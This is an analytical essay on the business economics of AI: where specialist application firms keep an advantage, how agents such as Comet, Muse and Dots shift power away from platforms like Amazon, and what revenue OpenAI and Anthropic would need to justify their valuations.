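For example, a company may require a manager to approve expense claims above $500. An expense system stores this limit as one setting. If employees write their own instructions for agents, the limit may end up in 200 saved prompts. When the company lowers the limit to $300, someone has to find, change and test each prompt. At half an hour each, that takes 100 hours, and an agent with an overlooked prompt will keep approving claims under the old rule.

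A specialist firm can sell its product as a way to avoid this. The idea is plausible, but *Going Headless?* doesn't estimate the cost. It also compares agents with well-managed systems, but many companies already keep informal rules in spreadsheets and employees' heads. A better agent could find and update the 200 prompts itself, and a model provider could sell a register of approved instructions. Someone at the company would still have to decide what the rule is and take responsibility for it.

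### Proprietary data

Some data show a model how to do a task, such as contracts that lawyers have marked up. Better models need fewer of these examples, so the advantage from owning them should shrink. Other data record facts that a model can't infer, such as the terms of a company's last ten unpublished deals, and these become more useful as models improve.

Martin Quinn and Dominik Gutt's study of 4.9 million questions on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, suggests that knowledge of simple, familiar problems loses value first. Wessel et al. report that casual users asked 18.2 percent fewer questions after ChatGPT's launch, and that the remaining questions were more complex and novel. Models have improved greatly since then and can probably answer many of those harder questions too.

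Refusing to share data doesn't always protect its owner. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) considers an AI company that competes with a firm for an audience and can either buy the firm's data or pay experts to produce data. Suppose a publisher's data would raise a model provider's profit by $10 million, and selling it would cost the publisher $4 million in lost sales. If experts would charge $15 million for equally good data, the provider won't hire them, so the publisher can refuse to sell or ask for any price between $4 million and $10 million.

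If experts would charge only $3 million, the provider will get what it needs even if the publisher refuses to sell. The publisher then loses the $4 million in both cases, and can get at most $3 million for its data. Exclusive data therefore protects a firm only while it costs more to reproduce than it is worth to the provider. Models that learn from fewer examples lower that cost.

In professional work, much of the most valuable data belongs to the customers. A law firm can give its past contracts to Harvey this year and to a competitor next year.

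### Systems of record

A *system of record* is the data store that an organisation treats as its official record of something, such as its accounting ledger. AI should make these systems easier to leave. An agent can write the program that converts old files to a new format, and employees who work through an agent have fewer new screens to learn. But the organisation still needs one official version, with a reliable history of who approved what, and it may not want to move that history during a lawsuit, even if the move is cheap.

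*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes a similar argument about cloud companies. It argues that customers stay with them because of the difficulty of moving huge amounts of data, years of integration with the customers' other systems, and government security approvals, and that access to a model doesn't tie customers to a provider in a comparable way. A specialist application that stores its customers' records should have a similar but weaker hold on them.

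That helps only the firm that holds the records. Harvey connects to document stores such as iManage, so iManage may be better protected than Harvey. The essay from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession describes Harvey as expanding beyond its assistant towards governing an ecosystem, which could strengthen its position.

Everlaw (2026), which sells software for lawsuits and investigations, calls itself the legal industry's system of record for that work. In November it announced that its annualised revenue had passed $200 million. Customers evidently still pay for such a product as models improve, but Everlaw also sells AI features, so the figure doesn't show how much they pay for the records.

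### Responsibility and professional sign-off

A lawyer remains responsible for a court filing even if software found every citation correctly, and better models won't change that by themselves. But this rule protects lawyers more directly than it protects the firms that sell them software. Similarly, the auditor who signs an opinion works for the accounting firm, not its software supplier. Hydari and Muzaffar allow for this when they argue that the "relevant organization" should keep control, since that organization may be the software firm, the customer or the professional. The law firm Freshfields has its own lawyers to take responsibility, so it can combine them with Claude and leave out the application firm.

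An application firm can own a narrower asset, the records and review steps that let a professional sign with confidence. Better models may make them less valuable. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs two hours to check a contract review from a general model, but only one hour with a product that links each statement to the relevant clause. The product saves $300. If a better model cuts the checking to 30 minutes without the product and 20 minutes with it, the product saves only $50, even though the lawyer's responsibility hasn't changed.

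This defence should therefore help application firms most with customers whose own review procedures are weak, and least with a firm like Freshfields.

### Customer relationships

In *Why Strategy is Changing in the Age of AI*, Bohnsack draws on research into agricultural and energy ecosystems to identify three kinds of complementor with lasting influence: technical specialists, firms that make separate tools work together, and trusted partners. In farming, the trusted partners are dealers and agronomists, who often have long-standing relationships with farmers and influence which technologies farmers try and which they keep. Bohnsack suggests that a complementor ask what would break if it disappeared, which is close to the definition of added value.

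An AI firm's counterpart to the agronomist is a team that knows how a particular bank approves software and whom to call when something fails. Better models can take over much of the training, setup and routine support that the team provides, but they don't automatically give a newcomer the bank's trust or security approval. Model providers can also earn that kind of trust and approval, as Anthropic's contract with Freshfields shows.

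Firms seem to think this contact is worth protecting. AllMind's *OpenAI's ChatGPT App Store Took Aim at Apple*, a summary of a news report, says the store had more than 300 integrations six months after launch, but they had limited functions and low visibility. Partner companies were reluctant to let OpenAI handle their customer relationships and payments. Developers also complained of slow approvals and faulty tools, so this reluctance only partly explains the weak results.

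### What the 2026 revenues and some failures show

Harvey is the most prominent success so far. *Harvey raises at a $15.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) put its annualised revenue at $350 million in early August 2026, and a month later the company said it had passed $400 million. The $15.5 billion valuation is nearly 39 times the $400 million figure, so investors must expect the revenue to last and grow a great deal.

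Total revenue doesn't show whether customers stay. Suppose a firm grows from $200 million to $400 million in a year. It may have lost $10 million of its old business and won $210 million of new business, or lost $60 million and won $260 million. In the second case, the firm has a much weaker hold on its customers. This matters for Harvey because many lawyers reportedly barely use the licences their firms pay for.

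If accountability assets matter, as Hydari and Muzaffar theorize, customers should renew more often and accept higher prices when a product's evidence and review systems are hard to reproduce, even when competing products do the underlying task equally well. An investigator could test this by comparing renewals and prices for audit-record systems and plain extraction tools before and after a new model closed the gap in accuracy.

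*Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Harvey has also bought Guardrails AI. Guardrails makes software that checks the outputs of language models, so Harvey apparently thinks output revision is worth owning. But a model provider could have bought the same company.

Products without such assets have had a harder time. In 2023 Wolfram and others built plugins for ChatGPT, but OpenAI later discontinued them. According to SeedToScale's *The platform gravity problem*, an investor's blog post, by launching Agent Kit, a tool for building agents, in October 2025, OpenAI took over functions that dozens of start-ups were developing. The post doesn't establish how many of those start-ups failed. Rossum, which extracts data from business documents, was independent until Coupa, a maker of purchasing software, acquired it in May 2026. Acquisition is a natural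 end for a company that makes a component, though the sale may have been good for Rossum's owners.

Cursor also fits the theory fairly well. Programmers can find many mistakes quickly by running the code, and Hydari and Muzaffar classify writing software, but not approving its release, as modular work. Claude Code was therefore a close substitute for Cursor, and Cursor's weak defences are more evident in its negative gross margin than in its revenue.

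### When the model provider accepts the liability

A model provider can take on accountability itself by hiring auditors and lawyers, buying a company that holds the records, or promising to pay for mistakes. If a model makes a serious error in one out of 1,000 contract reviews, and each error costs $50,000, the expected loss is $50 per review. If a lawyer's check costs $200, the provider could offer a warranty for $80, and both sides would gain wherever the customer is free to skip the check.

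Hydari and Muzaffar accept that responsibility can move in this way. They expect certification, warranties and insurance to turn some integrated work into components. As precedents, they cite the software lawyers now use to sort documents for large lawsuits and the automated advisers that manage investment portfolios, although these advisers still owe clients the same legal duties as human advisers.

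Their reply to the wider objection is that a provider will invest in general abilities first and leave specialised systems to specialists. Better planning or reasoning is useful in every industry, while a system for audit evidence is useless in a hospital. This argument is persuasive for small markets. A provider won't spend $50 million on a system that could earn $20 million, but it might if the system could earn $200 million, so application firms in law and accounting are less protected than those in a narrow field such as turbine maintenance.

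A warranty also has limits. It can compensate a lawyer for a loss, but it can't stop a court from disciplining her. A single fault could also cause many errors at once. With 100,000 reviews a month, an error rate of one in 1,000 costs the provider about $5 million a month. If a faulty update raises the rate to one in 100, that month costs $50 million. An application firm that offered the same warranty would face the same risk with less money to pay claims, though it could move its customers to another model.

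If Anthropic could obtain an application firm's records, review systems and customers only by buying the firm, the owners would capture much of the value of those assets in the sale price. Hiring experts threatens the owners more, because a provider whose experts can build an equivalent system for $50 million has no reason to pay much more than that for the firm.

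## AI agents that stand between users and existing platforms

A general agent that can replace the screens of a specialist product can also replace those of a shop or an office program. Consumers began to use such agents in large numbers in late 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September for its more expensive subscriptions and opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month on December 2. Dots can send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. The number of Muse accounts suggests that many people have tried an agent, but it doesn't measure how much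 they buy through one.

### One purchase by three routes

A shopper who wants a kettle can search Amazon herself or have the assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, shop inside her Amazon account. She could also have used Instant Checkout, which OpenAI launched in September 2025 to let people buy from outside shops without leaving ChatGPT.

| Step | Amazon directly | Comet in her Amazon account | Instant Checkout, as launched |
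|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the request | Amazon | Perplexity | OpenAI |
| Ranks the offers | Amazon | Amazon orders the page, Perplexity's assistant chooses from it | OpenAI |
| Holds the account | Amazon | Amazon | OpenAI for the chat, the shop for the order |
| Takes payment | Amazon | Amazon | The shop, through a payment processor |
| Keeps data | Amazon | Amazon has the order, Perplexity receives the request and images of the pages | OpenAI has the request, the shop has the order |

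Comet loads Amazon's pages on the shopper's own computer, like any other browser. Its assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next, according to the court's description as reported in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

When Perplexity's Comet assistant buys a kettle on Amazon, Amazon still earns its commission but may lose advertising income. Suppose the seller pays Amazon a $6 commission and spends an average of $3 per kettle on advertisements in Amazon's search results. An assistant working from a list of requirements has little reason to prefer the advertised kettles. If sellers stop paying for advertisements that no person sees, Amazon's income per kettle falls from $9 to $6. The seller might keep the $3, use it to cut the price, or pay it to Perplexity for a place in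 the assistant's recommendations.

Perplexity has argued in court that Amazon sued to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalised pages and so show people products chosen without regard to their shopping history. Both claims can be true, because the pages that help customers also carry Amazon's advertising.

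Amazon also loses the first contact with the customer. When she next needs a toaster, she may ask the assistant before thinking of any shop, and Amazon then has to compete for a sale she would once have given it out of habit.

Amazon could block the assistant, but some shoppers would then buy elsewhere. In the example, Amazon earns $6 from each kettle the assistant buys and $9 from each shopper who comes back to search the site themselves. Blocking therefore pays only if more than two-thirds of the assistant's users come back. A little-known shop should welcome agents, because few people would visit it otherwise. Blocking could also become less profitable for Amazon as people get used to shopping through an agent, because fewer might come back.

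### Why agents might weaken platforms

Suppose comparing a kettle's price at a second shop would save a shopper $2 on average but take ten minutes, which she values at $3, so she doesn't do it. If an agent can make the comparison for 10 cents, she gains $1.90 on average, so she starts to multihome, or use several shops, without any effort.

Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, extend this argument to digital platforms in general. Agents can translate between data formats, which removes much of the cost of connecting two services. They can also operate websites made for people, so a platform that refuses to offer an API can't easily keep them out. Marro and Torr conclude that closing a platform will no longer protect it, and that users will be able to move or multihome without losing their data or contacts. On WebArena, which tests agents on website tasks,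 the best success rate rose from about 9 percent in 2023 to 71.6 percent in January 2026, close to the human score of 78 percent.

This is good evidence that agents can use websites that allow them. But WebArena's sites are copies hosted by researchers, and they don't try to detect and block agents, as a real shop can.

By making it easier to compare and switch platforms, agents remove only the advantages that depended on this being difficult. Amazon also has warehouses and fast delivery, so an agent that has to get a kettle to a shopper by tomorrow might choose Amazon more often than she would herself. The platforms with the most to lose resell what others offer on similar terms and depend on customers not comparing alternatives.

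### Why an agent's maker might become the new orchestrator

Marro and Torr concede that lock-in may move from the platforms to the agents. An agent's maker chooses the shop whenever the user doesn't name one. Over time the agent also stores data about the user, such as her shoe size, her allergies and which products she sent back. It may also have a record of what she bought from every shop, not just from Amazon. If she can't take this data to a competing agent, she has made an investment with low fungibility, much like a studio that writes code for one console.

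Shops then face what the economist Mark Armstrong called a competitive bottleneck. Each shopper probably relies on one main agent, while a shop wants to reach all shoppers. Even if agents compete fiercely for users, each controls access to its own. Suppose Muse's 10 million account holders each bought one $40 item a month through it, for a total of $400 million. If a change in ranking moved a tenth of those purchases from one shop to another, the second shop would gain $40 million in monthly sales and would pay a lot for the change. Meta could spend some of that money on attracting users, so shoppers might benefit at the shops' expense.

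Users would have trouble noticing that an agent's ranking was biased. A shopper who buys a kettle through an agent can easily tell whether it works, but she would have to repeat the search to find out whether the agent passed over a better one. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI lowers the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it, because checking takes scarce human time. They expect profit to move to firms that can vouch for a result and accept liability for it. An agent's maker could win a shopper's trust by promising to refund the difference if she found a lower price, but so could Amazon, which already handles her returns.

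Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, since both may miss the same errors. This is a serious concern when an agent checks whether a shop's customer reviews are genuine. It matters much less when an agent reports the price of an identical kettle, because a second company's agent can look it up for a few cents. An agent's power over ranking should therefore be weakest for standard goods and strongest for purchases whose quality is hard to judge, such as insurance or a contractor's services.

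### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Without a common standard, five agents and twenty services could need 100 separate connections. If each agent and each service implements the standard once, 25 implementations are enough.

A shop that supports MCP runs a small program called a server. The server gives an agent a list of tools, perhaps one for searching the stock and another for placing an order, and describes what each one does and what information it requires. The agent picks a tool, sends a request in the standard form and gets a result back.

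MCP doesn't determine which shops an agent connects to, which one it queries first or how it ranks their answers, so two shops with equally good MCP servers could have very different sales. Similarly, anyone can publish a web page using open standards, but Google decides where the page appears in its results.

OpenAI's rules for Instant Checkout show how small a ranking choice can be. OpenAI developed the technical standard behind the feature with the payments company Stripe and published it. Its launch announcement, *Buy it in ChatGPT*, said that products available through Instant Checkout got no preference in the results. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether they had enabled Instant Checkout as one factor in ranking them.

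An open standard still weakens an orchestrator in one respect, because a toolmaker that falls out with one agent's maker can reuse most of its integration work with another.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect standards like MCP to give the economy the shape of an hourglass. A personal interface at the top takes the user's request, a thin layer of shared protocols in the middle passes it on, and many specialist agents at the bottom compete to do the work. Klein and Wieczorek expect most of the profit to go to the top and bottom, because the middle becomes a commodity.

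Whether this arrangement lasts depends on the cost of checking the work. For a task that uses k specialist agents, Klein and Wieczorek put that cost at

bk^γ + dqk².

The first term is the cost of checking each agent separately. It rises more slowly than the number of agents if the same tests work for many of them, so γ is below 1. The second term is the cost of checking that the agents' results fit together, and q is the share of agents whose results must agree. The constants b and d set the prices of the two kinds of check. If b and d are $1, γ is 0.5 and q is 0.1, checking a task costs $3.60 with four agents and $9.23 with eight. The cost of the separate checks rises from $2 to $2.83, while the cost of checking fit rises from $1.60 to $6.40. Many small agents may therefore suit holiday planning, but a bank's ledger probably belongs in one system because everything in it has to agree.

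The formula is useful, but the theory around it is less consistent. Klein and Wieczorek say the hourglass fails if q grows in proportion to the number of agents in the market, yet q is a share and can't exceed 1. They also predict a few enormous orchestrators, which is hard to reconcile with a middle layer that earns little. The prediction makes more sense if the orchestrator also owns the personal interface, as OpenAI does with Dots and Meta does with Muse, because it could then steer users despite an open protocol underneath. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for business agents. They leave a full test of the theory to later work.

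### Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

Amazon sued Perplexity because Comet's assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop, finding strong evidence that it had broken federal and state hacking laws. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, then set the order aside on August 4.

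The appeals court reasoned that these laws apply to whoever "accesses" a computer. In its view, the shopper does that, using the assistant as her tool, because Perplexity's servers exchange messages with her computer and never directly with Amazon's. The court was also not persuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm, which included the possibility that the assistant would not find the best price. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), the court said that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

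The Ninth Circuit's ruling concerns only a preliminary order under hacking laws and leaves open claims about Amazon's terms of service, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). An agent that acts more independently, or that connects to Amazon from its maker's servers, might still break the hacking laws. Agent makers therefore have a legal reason to route the work through the user's computer, even though Amazon loses the same advertising wherever the agent runs.

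Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law, filing an amended complaint on September 21 (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. If the lower court agrees, the facts behind the August ruling may be disputed again.

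Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. TechSpot reports in *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

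After September, Perplexity was free of the hacking order but still faced the contract claims. The August ruling does not oblige Amazon to serve a shopper's agent, which limits Perplexity's victory. Amazon tells Muse users in a popup that an unauthorised agent violates conditions its customers have agreed to, so it bases the block on the customer's own contract.

### Who should decide whether an agent may use an account

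Most research on platforms is about when an outside firm should get access. An agent in a customer's account is different because the customer already has access and only wants software to use it for her. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether the software may do so, and how that affects what each side invests.

In the economic model, a user, an agent provider and a platform all invest before they bargain. The user sets out her preferences and learns to supervise the agent. The agent provider makes the agent reliable on that particular platform, and the platform builds its security and other systems. The three then split the value they create according to the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution.

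For example, using the proportions in the paper's baseline and leaving aside the risk of harm, suppose the user, the agent provider and the platform together create $100. The user and the platform can create $60 without the agent, and the agent provider and the platform can create $30 without the user's preparation. The user and the agent provider can create $25 without the platform's cooperation, but only if the user has a right to send an agent. If the platform can refuse the agent, the user and the agent provider create nothing on their own.

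| Party | Platform may refuse the agent | User has the right to send it |
|---|---|---|
| User | $33.33 | $37.50 |
| Agent provider | $18.33 | $22.50 |
| Platform | $48.33 | $40.00 |

The right moves $8.33 from the platform to the user and the provider, even though all three still cooperate. It also makes investment more attractive. If an improvement to the agent adds $6 to the value the user and provider could create without the platform, the right raises the provider's reward for it by $1. Without the right, the provider risks what economists call hold-up, in which the platform waits until the work is done and then demands a larger share.

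If users had a right to send any agent to a platform, agent providers would spend too little on safety, because the platform and other people would bear part of the damage when an agent leaked data or overloaded the site. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certified delegation, under which the platform would have to admit any agent that met a set standard but could refuse others. The standard could require clear permission from the user, a way to withdraw it, activity records and limits on traffic. Platforms know their own systems best, but they could use certification to keep competitors out, so Zhang and Xu prefer independent auditors under public oversight where the platform competes with the agents.

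In their simulation, the agent provider invests 1.01 units when the platform decides on delegation and 1.08 when the user does, compared with an ideal of 1.89. Giving users the right to delegate therefore raises investment very little on its own. Certification raises it to 1.96, mainly because the provider has to invest that much to pass. But the provider wouldn't choose to meet such a strict standard on its own, so it might need a subsidy or another inducement.

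The paper's numbers are illustrative, and some are inconsistent. In the ideal case, output is 12.39 and investments cost about 5.9 by the paper's formula, so total welfare should be about 6.5, but the paper reports 10.90. The direction of the hold-up effect follows from the algebra and is more reliable than any of the reported sizes.

One of the two more important assumptions is that the platform's investment doesn't affect what the user and agent could do without its cooperation. That is odd for an agent inside an Amazon account, which relies on Amazon's listings and delivery. If Amazon's improvements also made unauthorized agents more useful, they would strengthen those agents' bargaining position against Amazon. A right to delegate could then lead Amazon to invest less. In the simulation, by contrast, the platform invests slightly more.

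Second, the Shapley value gives weight to the $25 fallback even though the user and provider already get more than $50 between them by cooperating. The bargaining experiments suggested that such a fallback may matter only if the user and provider can use it during the dispute. Perplexity came close to that position once the Ninth Circuit suspended, pending appeal, the order barring Comet from Amazon. Muse's users are in a weaker position while Amazon's block works.

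The best rule also depends on the platform. Zhang and Xu contrast shopping with WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, which has had a similar dispute with the AI assistant Doubao. A shopping agent mostly handles its user's own affairs, but an agent that reads a user's messages also reads what her friends wrote, without their permission.

### Limits set by business-software companies

Companies that sell business software can restrict agents without blocking them. Slack, the workplace messaging service, belongs to Salesforce, which sells its own agents. In May 2025 Slack changed its developer rules to stop outside companies from keeping long-term copies of customers' messages. That hurt firms that sell tools for searching all of a company's documents and chats, because these tools usually index the data in advance.

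Slack also limited new commercial apps outside its official marketplace to requesting 15 messages a minute from a conversation's history, so reading 100,000 messages would take more than four days. It later announced a search service and an MCP server that let agents look up information as needed. MCP is an open standard, but Slack still decides how much an agent can read and whether it may keep any of it.

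Slack has a reasonable privacy argument, since hackers could steal an outside copy of a company's messages. The rule also favours Salesforce's own products. In Zhang and Xu's terms, the platform is certifying its competitors. An employer that pays for Slack may have more influence over it than a single shopper has over Amazon, because the employer can raise the matter when it renews its contract.

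### OpenAI's retreat from its own checkout

OpenAI avoided the dispute over accounts by inviting shops to join Instant Checkout. It began with American sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy and planned to add merchants that use Shopify. The shop handled the order and paid OpenAI a fee on each sale.

In March 2026 OpenAI said that the first version of its checkout hadn't been flexible enough, and that it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. This change is consistent with other ChatGPT partners' reluctance to hand over their customers and payments. It is equally consistent with the difficulty of keeping stock, tax and delivery details correct for thousands of shops. OpenAI gave up the payment step but kept the ranking of products, which is probably more valuable.

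With Dots, OpenAI has returned to making purchases for users. Because Dots act through accounts that the user already has, OpenAI no longer needs each shop to build a special checkout. But shops must still tolerate the agent, so Dots could meet the same resistance from Amazon that Muse did.

### Apple keeps the interface

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's own models, including those behind a new version of its assistant, Siri, on Google's Gemini models. Apple said its AI features would continue to run on its devices and private cloud system.

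Google supplies the Gemini model, which is the hardest part to build, but users still speak to Siri. Apple decides what Siri remembers, which apps it can open and which requests it passes on. Apple could also replace Gemini later without users having to learn anything new.

Reported payments between Apple and Google suggest how much that position is worth. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year to use its Gemini model. In 2022, Google paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to documents from the US government's antitrust case. Several companies could have supplied Apple with a good model, so Google's added value was at most the difference between Gemini and the next best model, whereas only Apple can set the default on an iPhone.

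The two sums aren't directly comparable, because the search payment is a share of the advertising income that Google earns from Apple's users. The model fee isn't yet funded by any such income. If Siri starts buying products for users, shops will have a reason to pay for a good position in its results, and they will have to negotiate with Apple, whichever company supplies the model.

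## How much revenue AI model companies need to capture

Apple reportedly planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for Gemini. Even on generous assumptions, OpenAI would need sales equal to several hundred such contracts to justify its valuation of March 2026. Peterson reached this result by taking the valuation as given and solving for revenue, the reverse of the usual method of forecasting revenue to estimate a company's value.

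### From a valuation to a revenue target

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Most of the cash that could justify those valuations would arrive years later, so Peterson discounts it to its present value. An investor who wants 15 percent a year will pay $100 today for $115 next year or about $405 in ten years, while one who accepts 10 percent needs only about $259 in ten years.

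The unknown is R_T, annual revenue in the final year T:

λP = Σ R₀(R_T / R₀)^(t/T) mₜ / (1 + r)^t + q R_T m_T (1 + g) / [(r − g)(1 + r)^T]

The sum over years t from 1 to T is today's value of the cash earned in those years. The last term is today's value of all cash earned after year T.

- P is the valuation, and λ is the part of it that the company's operations have to justify. Peterson's main cases set λ to 1.
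- R₀ is annual revenue at the start. Revenue then grows at a constant rate until it reaches R_T.
- mₜ is the cash margin in year t, the share of revenue left after operating costs, taxes, capital spending and working capital. It rises in a straight line from m₀ to m_T.
- r is the discount rate, and g is the growth rate after year T.
- q is the part of the later cash that counts, and is normally 1.

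OpenAI's R₀ is $24 billion, based on reported sales of about $2 billion a month. Suppose the discount rate is 15 percent, the margin rises from −10 to 25 percent over ten years, and revenue grows 2 percent a year after that. The formula then holds if revenue grows 49 percent a year over those ten years, reaching $1,321 billion. The table shows some of the steps, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Cash margin | Cash | Value today |
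|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | −6.5% | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | 178 | 7.5% | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,321 | 25% | 330 | 82 |
| All ten years | | | | 211 |
| After year 10 | Grows 2% a year | 25% | Grows 2% a year | 641 |

The last two rows add up to $852 billion, so about three-quarters of the price pays for cash that OpenAI would earn after 2036. That is a demanding assumption in a market where the developer with the best offer has changed every few months. If an investor counts only half of the later cash, OpenAI's required revenue rises to $2,168 billion.

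### The assumptions that matter most

The table gives the revenue each company would need in year ten, in trillions of dollars. The discount rate has the largest effect, followed by the final margin.

| Discount rate | Final cash margin | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | 1.32 | 1.47 | 2.79 |
| 15% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.68 |
| 10% | 25% | 0.57 | 0.64 | 1.21 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

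A margin of 40 percent would be very good. By a rougher measure, the business-software company ServiceNow kept 34.5 percent of its 2025 revenue as cash, and the consultancy Accenture kept 15.6 percent. Neither has to train a new leading model every year. Anthropic's gross margin is reportedly above 80 percent before training costs and the cloud companies' fees, so a 40 percent margin is conceivable, but Anthropic would have to spend a much smaller share of its revenue on training than it does now.

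Peterson's starting margin of −10 percent is too optimistic for OpenAI. The path in the example produces $14.6 billion of cash in its first five years, whereas OpenAI reportedly told investors to expect a deficit of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Spreading that deficit evenly over the first five years raises the required revenue from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion, or from $347 billion to $443 billion on the most favourable assumptions.

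### The share of customers' spending

Peterson next supposes that the world spends $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, including work that AI completes. OpenAI and Anthropic together would need 55.8 percent of that to reach $2.79 trillion, or 14.7 percent to reach $733 billion. The research company Gartner forecast about $1 trillion of such spending for 2026, though it defines the market differently. Spending would have to grow about 17 percent a year from that level to reach $5 trillion in 2036.

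The required share of customers' spending is c times s, where c is the fraction that reaches model providers and s is the fraction of the providers' receipts that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. If application firms, consultancies and others keep 60 cents of each dollar, c is 0.4. The two companies would then need 37 percent of model providers' receipts on the most favourable assumptions, which looks quite achievable, and 140 percent on the stricter ones, which is impossible. In that case, they would have to take over work that other firms now do or find income elsewhere.

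These results are conditions, not forecasts. Peterson doesn't predict that customers will spend $5 trillion or that either company will reach the required revenue.

### Newer valuations and sales

Both valuations have risen above the figures Peterson used. OpenAI raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

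Sales have grown faster than the valuations. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $81 billion, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's own expectations, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

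| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation used by Peterson | $852 billion | $965 billion |
| Valuation in November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |
| Annual sales used by Peterson | $24 billion | $47 billion |
| Annualised sales in November 2026 | About $50 billion | $81 billion |

Peterson's formula gives a higher target with the newer inputs and everything else unchanged. At a 15 percent discount rate and a 25 percent margin, the two companies need about $4.2 trillion of revenue in year ten, or 84 percent of the $5 trillion pool. At a 10 percent discount rate and a 40 percent margin, they need about $1.1 trillion, or 22 percent. Higher starting sales hardly lower the target, since most of the value still has to come from the distant future, but they reduce the growth needed to reach it. Under the stricter assumptions, OpenAI would now have to grow 44 percent a year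 instead of 49.

Part of each valuation is cash the company already holds. OpenAI has about $130 billion, according to Forlini's source, so its operations have to account for roughly 90 percent of its $1.25 trillion valuation. Setting λ to 0.9 would lower its target by about a tenth.

OpenAI's annualised revenue needs careful interpretation because it combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products (Landymore, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports actual revenue of $10 billion for the quarter, equivalent to $40 billion a year. A growing company should earn more at the end of a quarter than its average for the quarter, so the gap between this figure and the annualised one isn't suspicious in itself.

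OpenAI and Anthropic have very different margins. In the latest quarter, OpenAI's operating loss was $13.5 billion, more than its revenue. Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Excluding stock-based pay and a charge for an employee donation programme, its operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent a quarter earlier. Anthropic blamed the drop on computing bought under short contracts, which cost much more than its long-term supply. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million.

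Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion. Peterson's starting margin of −10 percent therefore looks too low for Anthropic, though it may deduct more costs than the cash flow figure does. This starting margin matters little, because Anthropic's modelled early losses have a present value of only about $6 billion, against a valuation of $965 billion. It matters much more whether Anthropic can keep 25 percent or more of a far larger revenue.

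### What a valuation leaves unknown

Investors could value a company at $1 trillion without expecting the revenue in Peterson's tables. They may think it has a 20 percent chance of being worth $5 trillion and an 80 percent chance of being worth nothing. The successful outcome would then require roughly five times the revenue in the formula, and the most likely outcome would require none. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to build AI that improves itself, and an investor who believes in that plan may not expect a steady ten-year path.

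Private funding rounds are even harder to interpret. New investors often get preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack, so valuing every share at the price they paid can overstate what the company is worth. Some investors also sell computing power to the developer and may pay a high price for their stake because they profit from those sales.

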